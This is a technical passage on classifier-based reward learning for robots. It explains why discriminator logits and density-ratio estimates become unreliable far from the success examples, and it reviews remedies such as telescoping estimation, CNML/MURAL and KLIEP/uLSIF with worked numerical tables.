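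This result doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses only the value of the reward r. A policy-gradient method averages r(x)·∇log π(x) over policy samples, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. Perfect separation can still stop learning if every sample gets the same reward, because the average is then that reward times the average of ∇log π(x), which is zero.

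When the logit is the reward, two policy samples with logits of −12 and −20 differ in reward by 8. D is 0.000006 for the first and 0.000000002 for the second, so a plot of D looks flat. Moving the first logit from −12 to −20 would lower the discriminator's loss by only about six millionths, so the data hardly constrain the difference in reward, but the policy's optimiser will still respond to it.

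### The density chasm

A classifier can separate two distributions almost perfectly and still estimate their density ratio poorly. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call a gap wide enough to cause this a *density chasm*. They built an experiment to isolate it.

The experiment has one dimension and two normal distributions, both with mean 0. One has a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ and the other a standard deviation of 1. In terms of rewards, the narrow one could be the success examples for a task with a very tight tolerance, and the broad one a policy that moves about at random. The true log-ratio is

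log( p+(x) / π(x) ) = 13.8 − c·x², with c ≈ 5 × 10¹¹.

The experimenters gave the classifier exactly this formula, including the 13.8, and left only c to estimate. With one unknown, they could find the lowest loss by trying values on a grid. A wrong model or a weak optimiser therefore couldn't explain a failure. But with 10,000 samples from each distribution, the value of c with the lowest loss was far from the true one.

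The two densities are equal about 5 × 10⁻⁶ from zero, and data near that point would determine c. But nearly all the success examples lie within 4 × 10⁻⁶ of zero, and the nearest of 10,000 policy samples is typically about 10⁻⁴ away, some twenty times as far out as the point where the densities are equal. Any c that puts the boundary inside this gap classifies the whole sample correctly. By a rough calculation, the loss is lowest at a c of a few billion, which is more than a hundred times too small.

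If c is three billion, the classifier would mislabel fewer than one in 10,000 new policy samples. But for a state at x = 10⁻⁵, ten standard deviations from the centre of the successes, it would output a logit of 13.5, almost the highest reward available, when the true logit is −36.

More data helps very little. Over the range of sample sizes Rhodes and colleagues tried, the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially. Two other common loss functions failed in the same way. The geometry of the samples also suggests slow improvement, because ten times as many policy samples bring the nearest one about ten times closer, which shifts the logarithm of the estimated c by a roughly constant amount.

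The paper's rule of thumb is that trouble starts at a KL divergence from p+ to π of about 20 *nats*, the unit for logarithms to base e. At a point with a log-ratio of 20, policy samples are e²⁰, or 485 million, times rarer than success examples, so an ordinary batch will contain no policy samples there. The threshold isn't sharp. For the two normal distributions above, the divergence is only about 13.3 nats in this direction, although it is about 5 × 10¹¹ in the other. Better support for the figure comes from a test on correlated normal variables in up to 320 dimensions, where a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats even with 100,000 training samples.

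In a test from the same paper, the experimenters trained a classifier to tell images of real handwritten digits from random noise, then used its ratio to build a model of the digits. They scored models in bits per pixel, where lower is better. Simple Gaussian noise alone scored 2.01, and correcting it with the classifier's ratio brought the score to between 1.96 and 2.01, depending on how they measured it. A single classifier gave a good final model only when the "noise" already came from a strong neural model of digits, which scored 1.12 before the correction and about 1.10 after it. If the analogy with rewards holds, the logit is most reliable when it is least needed because the policy is already close to succeeding.

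### Bridges across the chasm

The remedy in Rhodes and colleagues is to replace one easy classification problem with several harder ones. Between p+ and π they place intermediate distributions m₁ to m_K, which they call waymarks, and split the log-ratio into a sum:

log(p+/π) = log(p+/m₁) + log(m₁/m₂) + … + log(m_K/π).

A separate classifier estimates each term. Neighbouring distributions overlap, so both classes supply samples near each boundary. The method makes the waymarks by pairing a sample x₀ from one end with a sample x₁ from the other and computing √(1 − α²)·x₀ + α·x₁, with α rising from 0 to 1. On the one-dimensional problem, the telescoping estimate from 100 samples was more accurate than the single classifier's estimate from 100,000. In 320 dimensions it remained accurate up to 80 nats. But in the block task, a waymark between a success picture and a failure picture would look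 like a double exposure, with two faint blocks and two faint arms, which the robot's cameras would never produce.

Another weakness of the method is that each classifier trains only on its own two neighbouring distributions, but the sum evaluates all the classifiers at the same x. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this, but reported that it caused no trouble in their experiments and guessed that the parameters shared between the classifiers helped. Three years later, all three of them co-wrote *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), which argues that it does cause trouble. The paper places three waymarks between a narrow normal distribution at −1 and another at 1. Each of the four classifiers is accurate on samples from its own denominator distribution, but the classifiers and their sum are inaccurate on samples from the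 two end distributions.

Their alternative is a single multi-class classifier that learns to distinguish success examples, policy samples and one or more auxiliary distributions broad enough to overlap both. Each class has its own score h, and the log-ratio is the success score minus the policy score. For two pairs of one-dimensional normal distributions and 100,000 samples, the next table gives the average log-ratio over samples from the first distribution in each pair.

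| True value (nats) | Single classifier | Telescoping | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200.3 | 21.7 | 136.1 | 203.3 |
| 355.8 | 20.2 | 208.1 | 360.4 |

The two distributions are further apart in the lower row, but the single classifier's estimate stays near 20. If its output were used as a reward, success examples would receive about the same reward in both cases, although the true log-ratios differ by more than 150.

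The three-class result is impressive, partly because the scores were quadratic functions of x, which is the correct form for normal distributions. The formal guarantee assumes unlimited data and covers every x where at least one of the classes has positive density. In a region with 1,000 auxiliary samples but no success examples or policy samples, the classifier can learn that the success and policy densities are both small compared with the auxiliary density. It can't learn which of the two is smaller, and the reward depends on that. Adding a third class therefore doesn't solve the zero-count problem. Srivastava and colleagues found that the uncertainty of their estimates grew away from the two main distributions. They give no error bounds and note that performance depends heavily on the choice of auxiliary distribution.

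Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation*, distinguish the density chasm from a *support chasm*, in which the region common to both supports has a volume below some threshold. By this definition, even two identical distributions have a support chasm if they lie on a thin surface, as camera images probably do. The paper's method adds random noise along the path between the two distributions, so that the intermediate samples spread over the whole space. It also adds a little noise at the two ends. On the handwritten digits with Gaussian noise, it scores 1.29 bits per pixel, against 1.39 for telescoping.

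The paper also proves that noise at the ends changes the ratio at every x by only a small amount, proportional to the noise variance. But the proof assumes that the denominator's density stays above some fixed positive number everywhere, a condition Chen and colleagues call mild. For a reward, this would mean that the policy already visits every input at some minimum rate, so the result wouldn't cover the block on the floor or anything else the policy has never produced. No density over an unbounded space can satisfy the condition, because the total probability would be infinite.

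Adding noise gives every input a finite log-ratio, but its value depends on the noise the designer chooses. Suppose an input lies at distance a from the nearest success example and b from the nearest policy sample. After adding Gaussian noise with a small variance v to both sets, the log-ratio there is roughly (b² − a²)/(2v). With a = 5 and b = 6, this is 5.5 for v = 1 and 550 for v = 0.01. Arjovsky and Bottou, who had proposed noisy inputs for image discriminators, similarly noted that the distance between two distributions, when measured this way, depends on the amount of noise.

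### The ratio and its logarithm

Density ratios have a reputation for enormous variance, and it would be easy to blame that for the failures above. For the logit reward the blame is mostly misplaced. Let the policy's samples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the success examples one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio at x is exp(μx − μ²/2). Its average over policy samples is 1, and the average of its square is

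E[ exp(2μx − μ²) ] = exp(2μ² − μ²) = exp(μ²).

The log-ratio is μx − μ²/2, a straight line in x, so its variance is only μ².

| μ | KL divergence (nats) | Average squared ratio | Variance of the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,103 | 9 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 25 |

At μ = 3, the average ratio over 10,000 policy samples has a standard error of 0.9, nearly as large as the true average of 1. The average log-ratio over the same samples is −4.5, with a standard error of only 0.03. A reward that contains the ratio itself also varies widely between samples. The FAIRL reward, −ℓ·e^ℓ, has the same average of −4.5 under the policy, but its standard deviation is about 1,245, compared with 3 for the logit.

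This calculation assumes that the true log-ratio is known. In the density chasm, the classifier has learned the wrong function, so averaging its output over more policy samples reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias. Smooth, low-variance rewards during training are therefore no evidence that the logits are accurate.

The logarithm also causes problems for ratios near zero. In the empty region A, the data allowed ratios from 0 to 15, but on the log scale this range has no lower bound. Although taking logs compresses the large ratios of inputs that are much more typical of success than of the policy, it magnifies the uncertainty about inputs that the success examples happened to miss.

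### Memorised successes

When the success examples are few, a network can also memorize them individually. The clearest evidence comes from image generation. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) tracks a discriminator's outputs on three sets of images: real images it trains on, real images held back for checking, and generated images. As overfitting sets in, the outputs for training images and generated images move apart symmetrically around zero. The outputs for the held-back images drift towards those for the generated images, even though the held-back images are real.

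The paper measures overfitting as the gap between the discriminator's average logits for training and held-back images, divided by the gap between its average logits for training and generated images. If the average logits are 8 for training images, −4 for held-back images and −8 for generated images, the ratio is 12/16, or 0.75. A ratio of 0 means no overfitting, and a ratio of 1 means the discriminator gives held-back real images the same average logit as generated ones.

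For a robot, an unseen real image corresponds to a new success. Suppose a user supplies about 80 pictures of success, and the policy then gets the block onto the mark with the arm at a slightly different angle from any of them. A discriminator that has memorised those pictures will give this success about the same reward as a failure. Retraining makes this worse, because the new picture is then added to the negatives with label 0.

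The 2020 paper's remedy is to show the discriminator only randomly altered images, real and generated, and to increase the alterations as overfitting grows. A later survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), reports that overfitting no longer occurred with this method, even on small data sets. When the discriminator provides a reward, the alterations must preserve the visual evidence of whether the task succeeded. Shifting the image by a few pixels is probably safe, but blanking out a random patch could hide the block.

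Holding back images leaves fewer for training, so *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* also offers a measure that needs no held-back set, the share of training images with positive outputs. This measure is less suitable for rewards because early in training a policy nearly always fails, so a discriminator will give every success example a positive logit even if it has memorised nothing. Comparing the examples with held-back successes avoids this problem, since a discriminator that has not memorised the examples scores both highly. But the comparison takes some of the 80 pictures out of training, and it can detect memorisation only among the kinds of success that the user photographed, since an arm pose missing from all 80 pictures is missing from the held-back ones too.

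## How networks fill in the region without data

The training loss doesn't depend on D's output when the block is on the floor, but a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so fitting the samples also changes its output there. The network's architecture, initial weights and regularisation then determine the reward for that state.

### Two networks that fit the same samples

Let x be a single number, and suppose that every success example and every policy sample lies between −3 and 3. Both networks below use the common *ReLU* activation, written (u)₊, which returns u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. Their logits are

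A: z(x) = 2·(x)₊ − 2·(−x)₊ = 2x

B: z(x) = 2x − 4·(x − 3)₊.

| x | −3 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | −6 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Logit of B | −6 | 6 | 0 | −8 | −28 |

The networks agree at every sample, so they have the same loss and accuracy. Held-out samples from the same range can't distinguish them either. But a policy that reaches x = 10 gets a reward of 20 from one network and −8 from the other. Either sign could be correct, because the true logit at x = 10 is 20 for the bell curves of equal width and about −101 for the narrower success distribution.

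Network B has an extra hidden unit that is off for every sample, so it doesn't affect the output there and its weights have zero gradient. Training therefore leaves them at their initial values. If its random output weight had been +4 instead of −4, the reward at x = 10 would have been 48. *Weight decay*, a penalty on the squared weights, would gradually shrink the unit's weights and turn B into A. In this example, regularisation favours the reward that rises for ever, without any evidence from that region.

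Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a general version for regression. Suppose two candidate functions differ by at most ε (root mean square) on the training range, and each of n observations has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Then, for whichever function is harder to identify, any test is correct with probability at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For A and B, ε is zero, so the bound is 1/2, which is chance. In one experiment, a network learned sin x between −π and π with an error of 0.3%, but its error between π and 3π was 156%. When the designer supplied the missing periodic structure by giving the same architecture sin x and cos x as inputs, the error was 0.3% in both ranges.

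Samples just beyond the boundary would also distinguish between functions that fit the existing data equally well. When a discriminator is trained, the policy provides such samples if it goes past x = 3, but they are all labeled 0.

### Straight lines far from the data

The tail of network A is typical of ReLU networks. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and while that pattern stays fixed the logit is *affine*, meaning that z(x) = v·x + a for some constant v and a. The patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex regions. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves outward along a ray. A ray that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one. From there on,

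z(αx) = α·(v·x) + a.

Unless v·x is zero, the logit grows linearly in one direction or the other, and D tends to 1 or 0.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for any number of classes, the probability of some class tends to 1 along almost every ray. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, average or max pooling, and a linear output layer. It requires that no two classes have the same linear part in any region, which for a single logit means that its linear part is never zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, doesn't stop the probability from tending to 1. The theorem doesn't specify how far out this happens or for which class, and the class matters more for a reward.

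In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show that a network's predictions can become nearly linear just outside the training range. For two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss, in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, they prove that the slope along a ray approaches its limit with an error that shrinks like 1/t at distance t. In their experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99, across various depths, widths and learning rates. A discriminator uses logistic loss, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but the same behaviour seems likely.

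For the bell curves with σ = 0.5, the true logit is a downward parabola. A network that matched it perfectly up to x = 2.5 and then continued in a straight line would give about −16 at x = 10, where the correct value is −101. The sign is right because the data reached past the peak. If the data had stopped at x = 1.5, a straight line continued from there would have risen.

Many current networks, including most transformers, use smooth activations such as GELU. A single GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, but a network that combines units with positive and negative input weights can diverge on both sides. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 64 hidden units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range its output kept growing on both sides, with slopes of +5.50 and −5.93, because 34 units had positive input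 weights and 30 had negative ones. Of 15 such networks with between 4 and 128 units, 14 diverged on both sides. In the exception, every input weight was positive and the left tail went flat. Hein and colleagues call the equivalent failure of their own condition "hardly imaginable" in a normally trained network, which is probably fair for large networks but not for very small ones. A network with sigmoid units levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, so the choice of activation can determine whether a learned reward has a ceiling.

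Pixels have a fixed range, so images can't be scaled up indefinitely, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't apply to them directly. To test how much this range limits overconfidence, they scaled up each image of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident of some class, then projected the result back into the valid pixel range. The next table gives the median scaling factor and the share of projected images on which the network was still more than 95% confident. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

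| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Still overconfident, ordinary training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Still overconfident, noise training | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The bounded range gave ordinary networks almost no protection. The last row shows networks that Hein and colleagues trained to be unsure about noise. Half of each batch was noise, and for each noise image the program searched nearby for the image with the highest confidence and lowered the confidence there. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise without this search had 10% confidence on plain noise, which is chance for ten classes, but 98.5% on the highest-confidence image near each noise image. With the search, the second figure fell to 11.2%.

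### Drift towards a constant

Other experiments with images suggest the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards a single value. This value was close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training set. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text and three loss functions. A discriminator trained on balanced classes and following this pattern would tend towards D = 1/2 and a logit of 0 on images unlike its training data.

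Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. Training aligns the weights with the few directions that the training features occupy. Features of an unfamiliar input lie mostly outside those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the constant terms dominate the output.

The two findings are compatible because the studies changed the inputs differently. Hein and colleagues enlarged the input until the linear part dominated, whereas Kang and colleagues rotated images, added noise or changed their style. Even the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the first study was less confident on noise (82.5% on average) than on real test photographs (94.9%), though still far above the 10% of a uniform guess over ten classes. Rocha and colleagues add that a probability can't diverge, since it lies between 0 and 1, but a logit used as the reward can. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024)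 point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input separately, keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation doesn't guarantee bounded logits.

Kang and colleagues don't know exactly when the drift occurs, and they list adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to change the prediction, among the exceptions. Their results describe the average unusual image, which is not what a policy trained to maximize reward samples.

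### What each remedy assigns far away

Several kinds of classifier behave better far from the data, but they don't agree on the value to return there.

| Classifier | D far from the data | Logit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 0 or 1, depending on direction | grows linearly, either sign |
| Radial basis functions | 1/2 | 0 |
| Extra class with a squared logit | 0 | −∞, if the extra class counts as failure |
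| Gaussian distribution over the weights | strictly between 0 and 1 | bounded, sign unchanged |
| CNML with a flexible model | 1/2 | 0 |

A *radial basis function* network adds up bump-shaped functions centred on the training points, each fading with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that the network's confidence also fades, and how quickly. For two classes, bumps of the form exp(−r²) and coefficients whose differences sum to 100, both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51 at any input more than about 2.9 units from the nearest training point. The same kind of guarantee would be desirable for neural networks in general, but Hein and colleagues call finding a class of networks that provides it an open problem. However, distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between pictures. Kernel-based ratio models use the same kind of bump.

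Another approach adds a third class, "none of these", and trains it on unrelated or random inputs. *ContraMap* (2026), a method for robot maps, uses noise for this. It shows that the extra class becomes more probable farther from the data, provided the data's density falls with distance, though the probability isn't calibrated. If the extra class has an ordinary linear output, one of the original classes can still have the highest logit far from the data. Rashid and colleagues therefore compute the extra logit from the squares of the network's features, with positive weights. This logit grows quadratically while the others grow linearly, so in ReLU networks it eventually becomes the highest along almost every ray.

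Whether this fixes the reward depends on how the designer computes it. If the reward is the log-odds of success against the other two classes combined, it tends to −∞ on unfamiliar states. If it is the success logit minus the policy logit, as in the three-class ratio estimator of Srivastava and colleagues, the extra class cancels out and the linear growth remains.

Approximate Bayesian networks average the prediction over many plausible weights instead of using one set. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a Gaussian distribution over the weights, or only over those of the last layer. If network A's slope has mean 2 and variance s², the averaged prediction has a logit of approximately

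z(x) = 2x / √(1 + π·s²·x²/8).

The numerator and the square root both grow linearly, so the logit levels off. For s² = 1 the limit is 3.2, or D = 0.96, and for s² = 4 it is 1.6, or D = 0.83. More variance also weakens the reward near the data. At x = 1, the logit falls from 2 to 1.7 for s² = 1 and to 1.2 for s² = 4. The sign never changes, because the method keeps the original decision boundary. If A gives the reward the wrong sign at x = 10, averaging will make the error smaller but won't correct the sign.

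Other neural methods have weaker guarantees. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six classifiers on three synthetic two-class problems. All were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test data, but none of the four neural-network methods consistently became uncertain away from that data. These four included two popular methods, ensembles and dropout.

### Refitting with both labels

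*Conditional normalised maximum likelihood* (CNML) measures how easily the classifier can fit each label to a state s. It adds s to the training data with label 1, refits the classifier, and records the probability p₁ that the refitted classifier gives to label 1. It then repeats this with label 0 to get p₀. The prediction is p₁/(p₁ + p₀). If s resembles many policy samples, the classifier fits label 1 poorly and p₁ is small. When s resembles nothing in the data, the classifier can fit either label, so p₁ and p₀ are both high and the prediction is close to 1/2.

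Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, derive an exact formula for a classifier with a separate entry for each state. Suppose s appears G times among the success examples and N times among the policy samples. The ordinary estimate is G/(N + G). Adding s once as a success gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding it once as a policy sample gives p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The common denominator cancels, leaving

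p₁/(p₁ + p₀) = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

Grefsrud and colleagues derive the same expression as the Bayesian estimate of an unknown frequency when all frequencies are equally likely beforehand. The estimated odds are (G + 1)/(N + 1), which is equivalent to adding one imaginary sample of each kind to every state. The table shows the resulting odds for the four states of the block task, with ten success examples and ten policy samples in the same proportions as before.

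| State | G | N | Ordinary estimate | CNML | Log-odds of CNML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the mark, arm withdrawn | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| On the mark, gripper touching | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| At the starting place | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.09 | −2.30 |
| On the floor | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0 |

For the first state, the refits give 7/8 and 2/8, and dividing the first by their sum gives 0.78. Both infinities are gone, and the floor state now has a value, which is more than five times the reward at the starting place.

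When the model generalises between states, CNML's output depends on which functions the model can express. With the data for networks A and B, if the model allows only straight-line logits, label 0 at x = 10 contradicts the many samples below 3, so with enough data CNML stays near 1 at that point. If the model's logits can also bend like B's, it can fit either label at x = 10, and CNML returns roughly 1/2. A model flexible enough to memorise any single point would return 1/2 even right beside the data.

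### The MURAL experiments

MURAL follows the VICE loop but replaces the ordinary classifier with CNML. The reward is the CNML probability itself, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues first compared classifiers in a two-dimensional maze, with the start at the top left and the successes at the bottom right. A classifier trained to convergence separated the two classes with a sharp boundary and gave almost no reward except at the goal, so an agent in the corridors had no signal to follow. With weight decay and early stopping, the reward varied smoothly, but it didn't identify the goal accurately and had local peaks where an agent could get stuck. An idealised CNML classifier, which counted visits on a grid, rewarded places the agent had rarely been. The neural version did roughly the same in visited parts of the maze, and its reward increased towards the goal in the rest.

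Exact CNML was too slow for training because every reward required two refits. Scoring one state took 15 to 21 seconds, so an epoch of 1,000 steps would have taken four to six hours. MURAL instead uses *meta-learning* to train initial weights from which a single gradient step approximates the refit for either label. This cut the time to about 0.009 seconds per state, and a maze epoch to 39 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for an ordinary classifier.

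The approximation also gives more weight to training points near the queried state. For each task, the experimenters tuned the distance at which this weight drops to a tenth, so they partly chose how far the reward extends from a success example.

The MURAL paper tests its method on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm (pushing a puck, opening a door and lifting a ball), a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robotic hand that repositions an object. Each task had 150 success examples. The classifier received coordinates and joint positions instead of images, and for the hand it received only the object's position. The comparison methods included VICE, VICE with a novelty bonus, exploration methods that ignore the success examples, a learned measure of distance to the goal, and two hand-written rewards.

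MURAL did better than the earlier goal-reaching and exploration methods on all seven tasks, with five random seeds per task. It also matched or beat a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance. VICE often got closer to the goal without reaching it, for example by moving to the opposite side of a wall from the goal. Five seeds are few, but the result was consistent across quite different tasks.

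Both novelty and generalisation from the success examples seem to contribute to MURAL's improvement. If MURAL worked only by rewarding novelty, its CNML classifier shouldn't need the success examples, but training that classifier on policy samples alone and adding its output to an ordinary classifier's reward worked poorly. MURAL had also visited only about 70% of the maze by the time it converged, skipping areas that didn't bring it closer to the goal. In another test, the experimenters divided the maze into a 16-by-16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that neighbouring places no longer had similar inputs. MURAL still solved this version in most runs and did much better than VICE, though not as well as in the original maze.

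In one experiment with incomplete success examples, an agent started in the middle of a two-sided maze. The five examples were on the far left. Five other rewarding places were on the right, closer to the start, but the examples included none of them. The agent trained with VICE went left and got stuck near a corner. The agent trained with MURAL explored both sides, found the rewards on the right and then concentrated there.

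### Ignorance or invitation

Predicting 1/2 for an unseen state is well justified because CNML minimizes the worst-case *regret*, which is the extra log-loss compared with a learner from the same model class that knew the true label. The CNML regret is log(p₁ + p₀) whichever label is true. For an unseen state in the table, it is log 2, or 0.69.

The discriminator's label records only whether a sample came from the success examples or from the policy. MURAL draws equal numbers of each, so 1/2 is a reasonable guess for the probability that a new sample is a success example, but a poor one for the probability that its state solves the task, since most states in most tasks don't. For example, if a robot has never knocked a block onto the floor, the lack of data is no reason to assume a 50% chance that the user wanted it there.

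A more pessimistic starting value shrinks the reward advantage of untried states but does not remove it. The formula can be generalized to (G + 2m)/(N + G + 2), where m is the assumed chance of success for an unseen state. CNML has m = 0.5. With m = 0.01, the floor state gets 0.01 and the starting place, after nine visits, gets 0.0018. The gap falls from 0.41 to about 0.008, which may be too small to attract the policy. But if the reward is the log-odds, the gap only falls from 2.3 to 1.7. For any m above zero, an untried state still ranks above one that the policy has tried and that never appears among the successes. This ranking is sensible as a belief, but it also draws the policy toward untried states.

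The drift that Kang and colleagues describe has a similar, unintended effect. A prediction equal to the class share corresponds to a density ratio of 1, whatever the class proportions. Until the policy matches the success examples, a state assigned this ratio earns more than the policy's average state would under the exact reward.

Retraining limits the attraction. In the tabular case, the reward for the floor state falls from 1/2 to 1/10 after eight visits and keeps falling, so the policy eventually stops seeking it out. In a simulator those eight visits do no harm, and MURAL relies on such visits to get around walls. On a real robot the first visit may cause damage, and the exploration that found hidden rewards in the two-sided maze would have found a hidden hazard just as readily.

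Uncertainty can also be used outside the reward. *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023) uses CNML to choose which goals an agent should practise. Kang and colleagues instead change the network's default output on unfamiliar inputs. In their image task, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4 and declining to answer scores 0. They trained a network to predict these scores. On unfamiliar images, its predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every answer and 0 for declining, so it declined more often, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never did. A success reward with a similarly low default would discourage a robot from tipping the block onto the floor for the first time, but in the maze it would also discourage the agent from entering the corridors that lead to the goal.

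## Fitting the ratio directly or through a classifier

A classifier estimates a probability, from which the density ratio is then calculated. A *direct ratio estimator* instead fits a function r̂(x) to the ratio p+(x)/π(x). Direct estimators mostly have the same trouble outside the support of the success examples, which suggests that estimating a probability first isn't the main cause. But they return different values there, and some of those values are safer as rewards.

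### Three direct estimators

We write E₊ for an average over the success examples and E_π for an average over the policy samples. *KLIEP* (Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) looks for the r̂ that brings the product r̂(x)·π(x) as close as possible to p+(x) in KL divergence. The product has to be a density, so r̂ must average 1 over the policy samples. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, state this as a constrained problem, which comes down to

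maximise E₊[log r̂(x)] subject to E_π[r̂(x)] = 1.

Menon and Ong (2016) note in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation* that a suitable penalty can replace the constraint, and the task is then to minimise E_π[r̂] − E₊[log r̂].

*uLSIF* (unconstrained least-squares importance fitting) minimises the squared error of the ratio, averaged over the policy samples. The true ratio r is unknown, but E_π[r̂·r] equals E₊[r̂], so expanding the square removes it:

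½E_π[(r̂ − r)²] = ½E_π[r̂²] − E₊[r̂] + a constant.

The usual model for r̂ is a sum of Gaussian bumps, or *kernels*, with one centred on each success example x_ℓ:

r̂(x) = Σ θ_ℓ · exp(−‖x − x_ℓ‖² / 2σ²).

The objective is quadratic in the coefficients θ. With a penalty of λ‖θ‖²/2, the solution is

θ = (H + λI)⁻¹ h,

where h_ℓ is the average height of bump ℓ over the success examples and H_ℓm is the average product of bumps ℓ and m over the policy samples. With 200 success examples, this means solving 200 linear equations, so refitting after each policy update is cheap. Cross-validation on the same squared error can choose σ and λ. Some coefficients may come out negative, and *Machine Failure Detection Based on Projected Quantum Models* (2026), a recent application, sets those to zero.

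*Relative uLSIF* changes the denominator. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, define the relative ratio as

r_α(x) = p+(x) / (α·p+(x) + (1 − α)·π(x)),

which never exceeds 1/α. They wanted this cap because the error of a divergence estimate based on uLSIF grows with the largest value of the ratio, and that value can be infinite even for two normal distributions. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) points out that only the matrix H changes, so the closed form survives.

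With α = ½, the relative ratio is 2p+/(p+ + π), which is twice the output D of the ideal discriminator. Anyone who uses D as the reward, instead of its log-odds, is therefore already using a relative ratio.

The four-state block task shows how these formulas behave in extreme cases. Suppose the samples have the same proportions as before and each state has its own coefficient, so θ = h/(H + λ). The relative columns use α = ½.

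| State | True ratio | uLSIF, λ = 0.1 | uLSIF, λ = 0.01 | True relative ratio | Relative uLSIF, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the mark, arm withdrawn | 6 | 3 | 5.5 | 1.71 | 1.67 |
| On the mark, gripper touching | ∞ | 4 | 40 | 2 | 1.90 |
| At the starting place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the floor | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

In the gripper state, the plain estimate is 0.4/λ, so the designer sets the reward by choosing λ. The relative estimate stays below 2. The floor state gets 0 in every version, but only because of the penalty. Its equation is (0 + λ)·θ = 0, which any θ would solve if λ were 0.

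### One family of losses

KLIEP, uLSIF and logistic regression look unrelated, but each adds up a simple function of r̂ over all inputs. At a single input x, the functions are

KLIEP: π·r̂ − p+·log r̂

uLSIF: ½π·r̂² − p+·r̂

Logistic: π·log(1 + r̂) + p+·log(1 + 1/r̂).

Setting the derivative of each objective to zero gives r̂ = p+/π. On the common support, the choice of objective therefore matters only when limited data or an inflexible model makes the estimate imperfect.

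Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, brought the existing estimators into one framework, and Menon and Ong extended the result to essentially any loss for estimating class probabilities. In every case, the extra loss from using r̂ in place of r is proportional to a *Bregman divergence* averaged over the denominator distribution, here the policy's:

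E_π[ φ(r) − φ(r̂) − φ′(r̂)·(r − r̂) ].

Here φ is a convex function, and the expression in brackets is the height of φ at r above the tangent line drawn at r̂. The curvature φ″ determines how heavily the loss weights an error at each value of the ratio. It is 1 for uLSIF, 1/r for KLIEP and 1/(r(1 + r)) for logistic regression.

Suppose the true ratio at some state is 100 and the estimate is 50. The three losses at that state are

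uLSIF: ½ · (100 − 50)² = 1,250

KLIEP: 100·log 2 − 100 + 50 ≈ 19.3

Logistic: 100·log 2 − 101·log(101/51) ≈ 0.30.

The next table adds two other errors, and shows how far each would shift a reward equal to the log-ratio.

| True ratio | Estimate | Error in log-ratio | uLSIF | KLIEP | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.69 | 1,250 | 19.3 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
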